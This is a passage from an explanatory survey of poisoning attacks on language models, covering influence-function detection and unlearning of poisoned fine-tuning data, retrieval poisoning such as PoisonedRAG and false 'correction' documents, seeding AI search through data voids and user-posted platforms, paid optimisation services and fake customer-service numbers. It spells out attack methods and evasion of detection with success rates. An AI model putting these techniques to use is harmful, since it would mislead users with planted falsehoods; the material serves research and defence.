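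Influence functions trace effects instead of wording. They estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in the weights that increases it fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large value, positive or negative, means the training example had a strong effect. For a language model, $H$ is far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations.

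Thota and Nilizadeh used this method on nine models that they had fine-tuned to summarise documents. In one attack, they changed a single fact in some of the training summaries. They ranked all training examples by influence, kept the top 20% and checked whether each summary agreed with its document. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the top 20% contained 74% to 81% of the poisoned ones. The paper reports a final recall of 86% to 90%, which is impossible if the method searched only that top 20%. If the recall figures count only the poisoned examples in the top 20%, the method found about 64% to 73% of all poisoned examples.

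To remove the effect, the researchers ran training backwards. Gradient-ascent unlearning adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the poisoned examples instead of lowering it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $B_t$ is a small batch of the examples identified as poisoned and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They used steps a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning and stopped if the quality of the summaries dropped by more than 5%. On average over all four attacks, the models no longer showed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of the affected cases, and summary quality hardly changed.

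Deleting the poisoned examples and fine-tuning again removed the behaviour completely, but took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning. Both methods also need the 14-minute influence calculation, so unlearning reduced the total from about 32 minutes to 28. The saving was greater for larger models, where the influence calculation took about three hours, each round of unlearning about eight minutes, and each new fine-tuning run several hours.

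An attacker who knows about the method can weaken it. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly over high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

Pretraining data would be much harder to clean this way. The experiments used at most 30,000 training examples, of which at least 2.5% were poisoned, whereas a pretraining corpus has billions of documents. The check for altered facts also worked only because every summary came with the document it was based on, and a web page about the Lindmoor spring comes with no such document.

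*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) proposes resetting and retraining only the parts of a model that poisoning has changed most, particularly some of its early layers. The researchers found these parts by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one, which a developer doesn't have if the pretraining data contained poison from the start.

### When the poison turns up late

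The only sure way to remove pretraining poison is to find every poisoned document, remove them all from the corpus and train again. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers to train their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights. Computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 would need about 2,800 times as much, or six weeks on 100 such servers, not counting post-training and any failed runs. Few developers would retrain a model that large to correct one false claim about a spring. They are more likely to train the existing model a little further or filter its answers.

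Delay makes all of this harder. Deleting the Lindmoor post protects future models only if no crawler has saved it yet, and doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still replace it for every user overnight. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or the models they have built from them, and those users may never hear of the problem.

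### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning in its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because people ask it medical questions. Once those requirements apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. The article doesn't prescribe a method or test.

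Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not mention data poisoning. Protecting the servers would keep out an intruder who wants to edit a stored dataset, but not the Lindmoor post, which the developer's own crawler collects.

In more detailed guidance from 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise developers to record where data came from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate later changes. The advice is voluntary and mostly protects data after collection. Because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their filters secret, outsiders can't tell whether these companies screen their training data for poisoning or how well any screening works.

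## How planted documents change a retrieval system's answers

Filters on training data do not protect against documents planted for retrieval. Researchers usually study these attacks by building their own RAG system, planting documents directly in its collection and asking it questions.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe *PoisonedRAG* as the first attack of this kind. For each question, they added five short texts to collections of millions of texts, and the system gave their chosen false answer about 90% of the time. The five texts totaled a few hundred tokens, compared with 420,000 for the 250 backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used, but each set of five targeted only one question.

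### Retrieval and adoption

A typical retriever converts the question and every passage in the collection into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's and gives the $k$ highest-scoring passages to the model.

Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the genuine collection, $P$ the set of planted texts and $r$ the answer the attacker wants. $E(q; D \cup P)$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever selects from the combined collection. A planted text $p$ then has to meet two conditions:

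$$p \in E(q;\, D \cup P) \qquad \text{(retrieval)}$$

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(q,\; E(q;\, D \cup P)\big) = r \qquad \text{(adoption)}$$

Zou and colleagues call the second one the generation condition. When preparing a text, they checked whether a model that saw only that text would answer $r$. They expected a text that passed this check to be more likely to work alongside others too. The attack success rate is the share of test questions that the full system answers with $r$.

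The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. A persuasive passage for the false answer may use different words from the question and rank too low to be retrieved. The researchers tested each kind of text separately on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they planted five texts and retrieved five passages.

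| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| A text written to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The false claims did not always need help to be retrieved. On HotpotQA, another set of questions about Wikipedia, the claims alone, written as ordinary-looking passages about the right subject, filled 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time.

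### From one planted passage to five

In an example from *PoisonedRAG*, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook". Suppose $k = 5$ and the five best genuine passages all name Sam Altman, with invented scores of 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. A planted passage with a score of 0.70 never reaches the model. One with a score of 0.80 comes third and pushes out the lowest genuine passage, so the model reads four passages that name Altman and one that names Cook. Each further planted passage replaces the lowest remaining genuine one if it scores higher. Once all five passages are planted, the context contains no support for Altman, and the model could get his name only from its weights.

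Zou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 and measured how the attack success rate changed with the number of planted passages among the five. The second column shows what the rate would be if the model picked one of the five passages at random and repeated its claim.

| Planted passages among five | Random pick | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
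| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time, though one or two would never have succeeded if the model had gone with the majority of passages. On Natural Questions, one planted passage succeeded 48% of the time against four genuine ones, so it had about $4 \times 0.48 / 0.52 \approx 3.7$ times the weight of a genuine passage.

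A likely reason is that the genuine passages often don't answer the question. A retriever selects text similar to the question, and a passage can be about OpenAI without including who runs it. Even without planted texts, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions test items correctly. A planted passage states its answer outright. The success rates don't show whether the model relied on the planted passage alone or combined it with genuine ones, a question *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) raises in its critique of the measure.

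The table assumes that the retriever has already selected the planted text. If it selects a single planted passage for only 60% of the ways people phrase a question, the attacker's chance of success on Natural Questions falls from 48% to $0.6 \times 0.48$, or about 29%.

### Five texts among millions

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three sets, all with short factual answers. One set, MS-MARCO, includes 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, GPT-4 made up a wrong answer, and the researchers planted five texts supporting it without using any knowledge of the retriever. Across eight models, from small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna to GPT-4, the attack's success rate was between 88% and 99%.

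The size of the collection made little difference, as the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages. A planted text only has to outrank passages close to the question, so adding millions of passages about other subjects does not make it less likely to be retrieved. Researchers still dispute whether the amount of planted text or its share of the corpus matters more in training data, but in retrieval it is the share of the $k$ selected passages that matters.

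Selecting more passages weakened the attack, but less than one might expect. With $k = 50$ and five planted texts, only about a tenth of the context was planted, yet the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The success rate rose again when the researchers planted more texts.

Tests on other subjects would probably not expose the attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the retriever selected a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

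The success rates are slightly too high for some models because a program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. One planted text said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber was the real composer, and the program still counted the attack as successful. When the researchers read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

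Some attacks failed even though every retrieved passage was planted. In one case, a text meant to make the system call a certain ion "sulfate" mentioned that people normally call it acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Zou and colleagues attribute such failures to the planted text containing the right answer. The model's training probably also helped it answer correctly.

### Fewer texts per question

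Planting five texts per question would be a lot of work for someone who wants to influence thousands of questions. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 texts to target up to 2,000 questions, about 20 questions per text, and reported success rates above 90%. The attack works because similar questions have similar embeddings, so a single text can be close enough to a whole group of questions for the retriever to select it for most of them.

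However, the attacker used those 100 texts to get the same output for every question, not to plant 2,000 false facts. The output was a link to a malicious website, a harmful computer command or a refusal to answer. In the default experiment, the planted text told the model to give users a link, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the response contained the address. Such an instruction is closer to indirect prompt injection than to a false statement like the Lindmoor claim. Twenty questions with different answers would need 20 false claims, and a text containing all 20 might not rank well for any of the questions. The attack also required access to the retriever's weights, which an attacker has if the system uses a public retriever but not if it uses a commercial search engine.

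Lu and colleagues kept a separate false answer for each question but limited the attacker to one document per question. Each document presents the false answer as a correction of an older answer, as in the passage about the cast of *Sense and Sensibility*. On the same three sets of questions, four models with 4 to 8 billion weights gave the planted answer 61% to 91% of the time. When the researchers limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it succeeded 22% to 46% of the time.

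The new documents had this advantage because the models were more willing to adopt a claim when the text explained why the old answer was wrong. They had it despite ranking lower in retrieval. On Natural Questions, one of the new documents ranked first for only 47% of the questions, whereas a PoisonedRAG text did so for 90%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) lists several other attacks that frame a falsehood as a correction, for example by claiming that the latest data confirm it. Such claims are hard for a model to dismiss, because one purpose of retrieval is to replace outdated knowledge with newer information.

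The MS-MARCO results allow a rough estimate of how often the models adopted a planted claim once it was retrieved. The retriever selected at least one of the new documents for 66% of the questions, and the models gave the planted answer for 61% to 63% of all questions. The study did not record whether the selected documents included the one written for that question. If they always did, the models adopted the claim more than 90% of the time after seeing it. The same calculation for the single PoisonedRAG texts gives 39% to 49%, close to the 44% that Zou and colleagues measured with one planted passage among five.

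Lu and colleagues tested much smaller collections than the originals, which made retrieval easier. For Natural Questions, they indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages, alongside 100 planted documents. Nearly half of the passages the retriever selected were planted. Each question had only one planted document, so most of the planted documents selected must have been meant for other questions, and they took places that genuine passages could have filled.

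The results also varied between runs. One table lists success rates of 88%, 80% and 62% on the three sets of questions, and another lists 71%, 70% and 56% for what appear to be the same model and settings. These differences of 6 to 17 points are larger than many of the new attack's leads over its closest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. But they are too small to explain the gap between 32% and 88% on Natural Questions, both measured on the same model. The finding that one persuasive document can be enough is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the attacks.

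### Models that repeat planted claims and models that abstain

In May 2026, *Needle-in-RAG* compared six models under five kinds of attack, including two versions of PoisonedRAG. It sorted the responses into three groups: answers that matched a planted claim, abstentions, and all other answers, whether correct or wrong for some other reason. The ranges below cover all five attacks.

| Model | Planted answer, Natural Questions | Planted answer, MS-MARCO | Abstained, both sets |
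|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 86–95% | 51–69% | 0–3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82–93% | 52–58% | 0–5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72–92% | 50–65% | 0–12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40–86% | 42–57% | 8–55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–57% | 32–40% | 21–49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3–6% | 3–10% | 88–97% |

The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of attack. On Natural Questions, the most and least successful attacks on Gemma 7B differed by nine percentage points, while GPT-5 mini repeated the planted answer at least 80 points less often than Gemma under every attack. Qwen 2.5 was an exception, with one attack succeeding 40% of the time and another 86%. On MS-MARCO, the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) repeated planted claims less often, but they rarely declined to answer. Most of the difference came from the models giving other answers instead, and the results don't show how many of those were correct.

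GPT-5 mini, in the last row, mostly avoided the false answer by giving no answer, so its result doesn't show that newer commercial models have solved the problem. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that attack success rates usually count a refusal as a failed attack. A system could appear very secure by refusing most questions, and none of the studies the paper reviews reported how often systems refused. An abstention rate of 88% or more would be a success for an attacker who wanted the jamming described earlier, where a planted document makes the system refuse.

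However, the planted texts may not have caused all the abstentions. The comparison doesn't include the six models' results on the same questions with a clean collection. If GPT-5 mini also abstained on most questions in that setting, the figures would reflect general caution, or difficulty with the test's instructions, more than an ability to notice suspicious passages. All six models are small, so the comparison can't show how the largest ones behave.

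The developer's instructions also affect whether a model repeats a planted claim. Zou and colleagues told their models to answer from the retrieved passages and to say "I don't know" if they could not find the answer there. A model that repeats a planted claim is following those instructions, even if its weights contain the correct answer. Instructions to compare sources, or to mention when they disagree, might produce different results with the same passages.

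### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

These experiments all assume the attacker can write to the collection. This is realistic for an employee with access to a company's files, or for anyone whose messages a help desk saves and later searches. An insider who can also delete genuine documents could turn one planted passage among five into the only one that answers the question.

On the open web, publishing a page does not guarantee that a search engine will index it or rank it highly. AI search may also rerank results by credibility, whereas the laboratory retrievers considered only similarity to the question. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia instead and cite the 6.5% estimate by Carlini and colleagues. That estimate is relevant to a chatbot built on a Wikipedia snapshot. A chatbot that searches the live site would find the false sentence only until an editor removed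 it or, if the chatbot had stored a copy of the page, until that copy expired.

The attacker in these studies also knows the question in advance. The attack still usually worked when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, though the success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. AI search, however, writes its own short queries, which the attacker never sees. In a test closer to this, with an agent that decided what to look up, the rates were 72%, 58% and 52%.

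The number of retrieved passages also matters. Most of the experiments used $k = 5$, so five planted texts could fill the whole context. The ChatGPT searches that Amani and colleagues examined returned dozens of web addresses on average, though the model may not have read every page in full. An attacker with one website would usually have only one or two pages among them. In the HotpotQA test with 50 passages, a small share of planted texts was still effective, but all five were almost certain to be retrieved.

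Many planted texts would also look odd on a real website. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that PoisonedRAG's texts are unusually dense with words related to the question and the false answer. When Zou and colleagues used their knowledge of the retriever to improve a text's ranking, some texts began with a string of unrelated words that didn't form a sentence. But *Ranking Is Not Deciding* notes that attackers without access to the retriever generally use fluent prose, and Lu and colleagues designed their false corrections to resemble ordinary documents.

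Most of these differences make attacks harder on the open web than in the laboratory, but the choice of questions makes them easier. The tests used questions with established answers, and the collections contained genuine passages about them, whereas an attacker on the web can choose a subject that hardly anyone has written about. Before Germain published his page, presumably nobody had ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so his claim had little or nothing to compete with.

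## Seeding the open web

Someone who publishes a page on the open web can only wait for a search engine to find it. The page has the best chance in a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that poor sources rank high, as was the case with Germain's subject.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described the problem for ordinary search engines, years before AI search. Its simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a community of about 500 people in Texas. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the name, and the few queries that Golebiewski and boyd found on Bing for February 2018 were probably their own. Anyone could have reached the first page of results with a new website and a little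 search optimisation, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led a user to the second page.

Other voids open suddenly. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searched for a town that hardly anyone had looked up before. Within hours, manipulators had linked the attack to the left-wing movement Antifa in the search results. A void can also form around a phrase. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the idea came from watching people build up a body of material around new terms. When someone invents a term, the first page about it has no competition in search results.

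A data void helps an attacker get a page retrieved and its claims adopted, and AI search hides how few other sources there are. Someone who looked up Harrold-Oklaunion in 2018 could see that the results were mostly weather forecasts and land prices, but a chatbot can turn a single page into several fluent paragraphs.

Few people ask about such subjects, which limits the attacker's reach. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who solve this by spreading the term on talk radio, on social media or in Wikipedia articles, so that curious people will search for it. The Lindmoor post has the same limitation. Few if any other pages answer "Does Lindmoor water dissolve kidney stones?", but only someone who has already heard of Lindmoor would ask that. Most people would ask which mineral waters help against kidney stones, and there the post would compete with many other pages.

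### What AI search cites

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University studied what an ordinary publisher can achieve. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to each of ten AI search services and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The services were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen).

A few websites received a large share of the citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. Some Chinese services often cited their parent companies' websites. Sites owned by ByteDance, Doubao's parent company, received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5 times their share on the other services.

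Of the ten sites each service cited most, an average of 8.2 accepted material from ordinary users. The researchers tried to open accounts and post harmless text on 22 platforms that accept user posts, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. On 18 of the 22, review took minutes or there was no visible delay. Reddit was stricter, because many of its communities require a record of earlier activity and delete posts freely.

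Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a citation–governance gap. A publishing platform checks posts against its own rules, and an AI company later presents some of them as evidence, though it has no control over who wrote them. False text could get in through this gap, but that doesn't mean the cited pages were false, and YouTube and Reddit have plenty of good information.

### Invented subjects with traceable details

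The researchers then published articles of their own. They gave each article details that existed nowhere else online, so that they could recognise their material in later answers. One subject was the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a fictional technique that supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Another was a fictional keyboard, and the third was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic. They placed 27 articles on nine publishing platforms and questioned all ten services every day for a week.

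News reports about such tests often fail to distinguish between a service citing a page, a service repeating the page's claims, and a reader being misled. Liu and colleagues checked whether answers linked to their articles and whether the text of the answers included their invented details, but they did not study readers.

| Subject | Services that cited the articles, of 10 | Responses citing an article | Responses with an invented detail |
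|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional protocol | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table overstate the articles' success because they cover only the services that eventually cited an article, and only from the day of the first citation. Of all 1,004 responses during the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained an invented detail.

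Citing the articles about the protocol often didn't coincide with repeating their claims. Once Perplexity had found the articles, it cited them in 13 of 35 responses but never repeated an invented detail. Doubao repeated an invented detail in 23 of 35. An answer that mentioned the 94.7% figure and then questioned it would presumably have counted as repetition, so repetition doesn't necessarily mean endorsement.

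To see whether the result depended on the choice of subject, the researchers repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a television show, a theme park and a bookstore. They published three articles about each and collected 210 responses per subject. For nine of the ten subjects, at least one response cited an article or contained an invented detail, which was enough to count as success. The strongest was a photography project, which eight services cited. The one failure was a scented storage box. From the answers, the researchers suspected that the services had misread or changed its name. DeepSeek cited none of the ten subjects. Overall, 32.4% of the 2,100 responses cited an article and 28.8% contained an invented detail.

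In the two experiments together, no fictional product drew citations from more than four services, while every other fictional subject drew them from at least five. There were only four products, so this may be chance, but data voids would also explain it. Nobody else has written about a bookstore that doesn't exist, while a question about which keyboard to buy already has thousands of real answers.

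Publishing more articles increased citations, but less than proportionally. In a further test, the researchers published between one and 20 articles about each of six fictional gadgets on a single Chinese platform. The gadget with one article received 24 citations, and the one with 20 articles received 128. Because the gadgets differed, some of that gap may come from the subject rather than the number of articles.

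Liu and colleagues say they do not claim to manipulate arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations reliably. They also avoided health, finance, politics and public safety to prevent harm. Their results therefore do not show how well a claim like the one about Lindmoor water would work, and a service may well select its sources more carefully for medical questions.

### Why some personal websites succeed

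One of the Fudan results seems to contradict the hot-dog case. To compare publishing sites, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about five little-visited travel destinations. They put one of each pair on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on a site it rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform always produced the first result. For one destination, the other site needed 20 posts before any service picked it up. For another, they put 40 posts on a WordPress site they hosted themselves, and no service cited any of them within a week.

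Germain, however, needed only one page on his own website, and so did Lily Ray, a search optimisation consultant. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes posting an article on her blog in January 2026 about a Google search update that never happened. She wrote that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews confirmed the update. When asked about the pizza, the AI Overview repeated that detail and linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also found the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other websites began to copy it.

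Much of the difference comes from the subjects. The travel destinations were real places that other pages already covered. The WordPress posts also competed with the researchers' own article on the favoured platform, which gave conflicting facts about the same place. Ray's update and Germain's championship were invented, and each had only one source at first.

The websites also differed. Ray suspected that her blog had an advantage because many sites in her field link to it. But Germain's site had very little traffic, so a strong reputation can't be necessary. Search engines may not have indexed the WordPress site yet after a week. The failure also comes from only one destination, and the researchers warn against deriving a general rule from it.

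Successful hoaxes are also more likely to become known. Germain and Ray had something to report because their pages worked, but people seldom write about hoax pages that go unnoticed. The Fudan experiments are a better guide to the odds of success because they include the failures.

Ray also found a false claim that apparently nobody had planted. In 2025 Perplexity told her about a "Perspective" update to Google's search rankings, which did not exist, and cited two marketing agencies' blogs. She suspects that an AI made it up in one article and that other automated sites copied it. If so, this is a retrieval error and not content seeding. The false claim still fills a void about as well as an attacker could manage, because several seemingly independent websites repeat it.

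### An invented company and its rivals

A test by Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation tools, comes closer to separating the website from the subject. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and built it a website. He then asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of which contained a false premise, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

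At this stage the new website was the only source. The two ChatGPT models he tested used it to answer 53 or 54 of the questions correctly. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often did not treat the company as real, although Google had indexed the site weeks before. Perplexity got about 40% of the answers wrong and sometimes confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. A new website can therefore be enough for one service but not another, even when no other source covers the subject.

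Makosiewicz then added a list of official answers to the website and planted three false accounts elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an article on the publishing platform Medium. The accounts contradicted each other and the official answers. The Medium article, presented as an investigation, corrected some of the other false stories and then gave a false founder and address of its own.

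| Product | Website only | After the false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Mostly correct | Planted claims in under 7% of answers |
| Gemini | Often doubted that the company existed | Planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| Perplexity | Wrong on about 40% of questions | Planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| Claude | Said the company did not exist | Said the company did not exist |

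Gemini, AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated claims from the Medium article. The article worked the same way as the false corrections Lu and colleagues planted. ChatGPT cited the official answers in 84% of its responses.

Makosiewicz concludes that AI "preferred my lies to my truths", but the experiment can't fully support this. Xarumei does not exist, so its official answers were as fictional as the investigation, and a model had no independent way to tell which was right. With real companies, an outside investigation is sometimes more accurate than the official denial. Claude's result is little evidence of resistance to planted text, because Claude apparently never saw any of the pages. The questions were deliberately leading, the test covered one brand, and Makosiewicz graded the answers himself. His article also ends by recommending Ahrefs' own service for monitoring what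 AI products say about a brand. The difference between ChatGPT and the others is too large for most of these problems to explain, but the percentages would probably be lower with ordinary questions.

### One comment on a popular page

An attacker targeting a subject that many pages already cover can add text to a page that AI search already uses. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied this with deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. When given 176 questions on 11 topics, three open-source agents kept retrieving the same user-written pages despite running so many searches. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons. Between 17% and 23% of all retrieved addresses led to sites such as Reddit, YouTube and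 Facebook, and more than half of those led to Reddit.

The researchers placed their own software between the agents and the search engine, and posted nothing online. Whenever a chosen page came up in the results, the software added a recommendation of about 13 words to that page's summary. Each recommendation was for something that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. For each topic, they chose only the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often.

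| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report cited it | Report named the invention | Named it, when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invention. When the search had returned the page with the planted text, 38% to 51% did (last column). The paper's abstract gives this second range as the share of reports that cited the planted text.

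The 13-word false sentence was prominent in this test because the software put it directly into a search summary of about 25 words, whereas a real search engine chooses which part of a long thread to show. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads on three pages per topic. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of reports still named the invention. Neither test included moderators, who might have deleted the comment before a search engine indexed it.

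Success also varied with the subject. When the altered page came up, 45% to 100% of reports named a fictional roadside-assistance service, compared with 0% to 30% for a fictional cryptocurrency. The researchers guess that the models are more sceptical of unknown investments. They later tested 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, adapted from Reddit posts. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of cases, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

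404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* connected the findings with ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and her co-authors attacked neither, because they would have had to post false text on the live web. They could only count the sources that two commercial agents cited. User-written sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three of 748). OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but these figures give little reason to think the attack would work equally well on both agents. The three agents the researchers did attack used GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model.

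404 Media adds evidence that people are trying this on the real Reddit. A biohacking community banned discussion of peptides because sellers had posted so much disguised advertising. One moderator described a post in which a seemingly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, then added a link to an app after people replied. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and bots had written some of the comments. Reddit told 404 Media that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years. Neither account shows how often such posts end up in AI answers.

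### Paying for visibility

Companies that want chatbots to mention them can hire specialists in generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI search cites or repeats it. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, such as rewriting a manufacturer's product pages so that a chatbot can find the correct dimensions. But the same services can spread false claims, and a provider need not check whether a claim is true.

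Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight aimed at the Chinese market and five at the English-speaking one. Advertised prices started at $280 a year in China and $29 a month elsewhere, and the providers claimed from five to more than 800 clients. These figures come from advertisements and don't show whether the services work.

To test one offer, the researchers made up a medical imaging technique called PedoSAT and bought the cheapest option from a Chinese provider for $14. They posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had posted before about unrelated trades. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented terms. The researchers had searched for those terms beforehand and found no results, so the posts were almost certainly the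 source.

The hour is therefore counted from publication, and the whole process took about an hour and a half. The experiment involved a single purchase, succeeded on one service, and tested the easiest kind of subject, a term that nobody had used before. A hotel that paid $14 to become the top recommendation in Paris would compete with thousands of other pages, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would succeed.

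### False phone numbers and shops

Fraudsters target questions that many people ask but few reliable pages answer in the exact form asked, such as how to reach a company by telephone. They planted false customer-service numbers in Google's search results for years before turning to AI search, according to a Gizmodo article on a report by the security company Aurascape. Aurascape found such numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

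In September 2026 another security company, Vigilance Security, described a larger campaign that it calls Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found planted contact details for 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The material appeared on social media and on government and university websites, with thousands of new posts every day. Copies remained in web archives after sites deleted the originals.

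The figure of 374 counts the brands that the attackers imitated, not how often chatbots gave out false contacts. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* also notes that the count is the company's own, not an independent survey. Lasker and his colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, which is a reason to measure rates over many queries, but a false number can harm the caller who receives it even if the model doesn't repeat it.

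Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers also rang some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes describes a milder version in which the call centre provides the service but charges far more than the official price. Kurir adds that nobody knows how many people the campaign has deceived.

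Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a property developer in Las Vegas who needed a shuttle and asked Google's AI for a cruise line's number. The man who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices, so the developer gave him his card details. The next morning he found fraudulent charges. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions other victims who lost money, though its summary is AI-generated. These cases show that a false answer can harm someone, but they can't show how often this happens, because people who checked the number first had nothing to report.

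*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Sites that imitated real shops, revived dead ones or sold counterfeits appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Results were worse for smaller brands, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the false ones.

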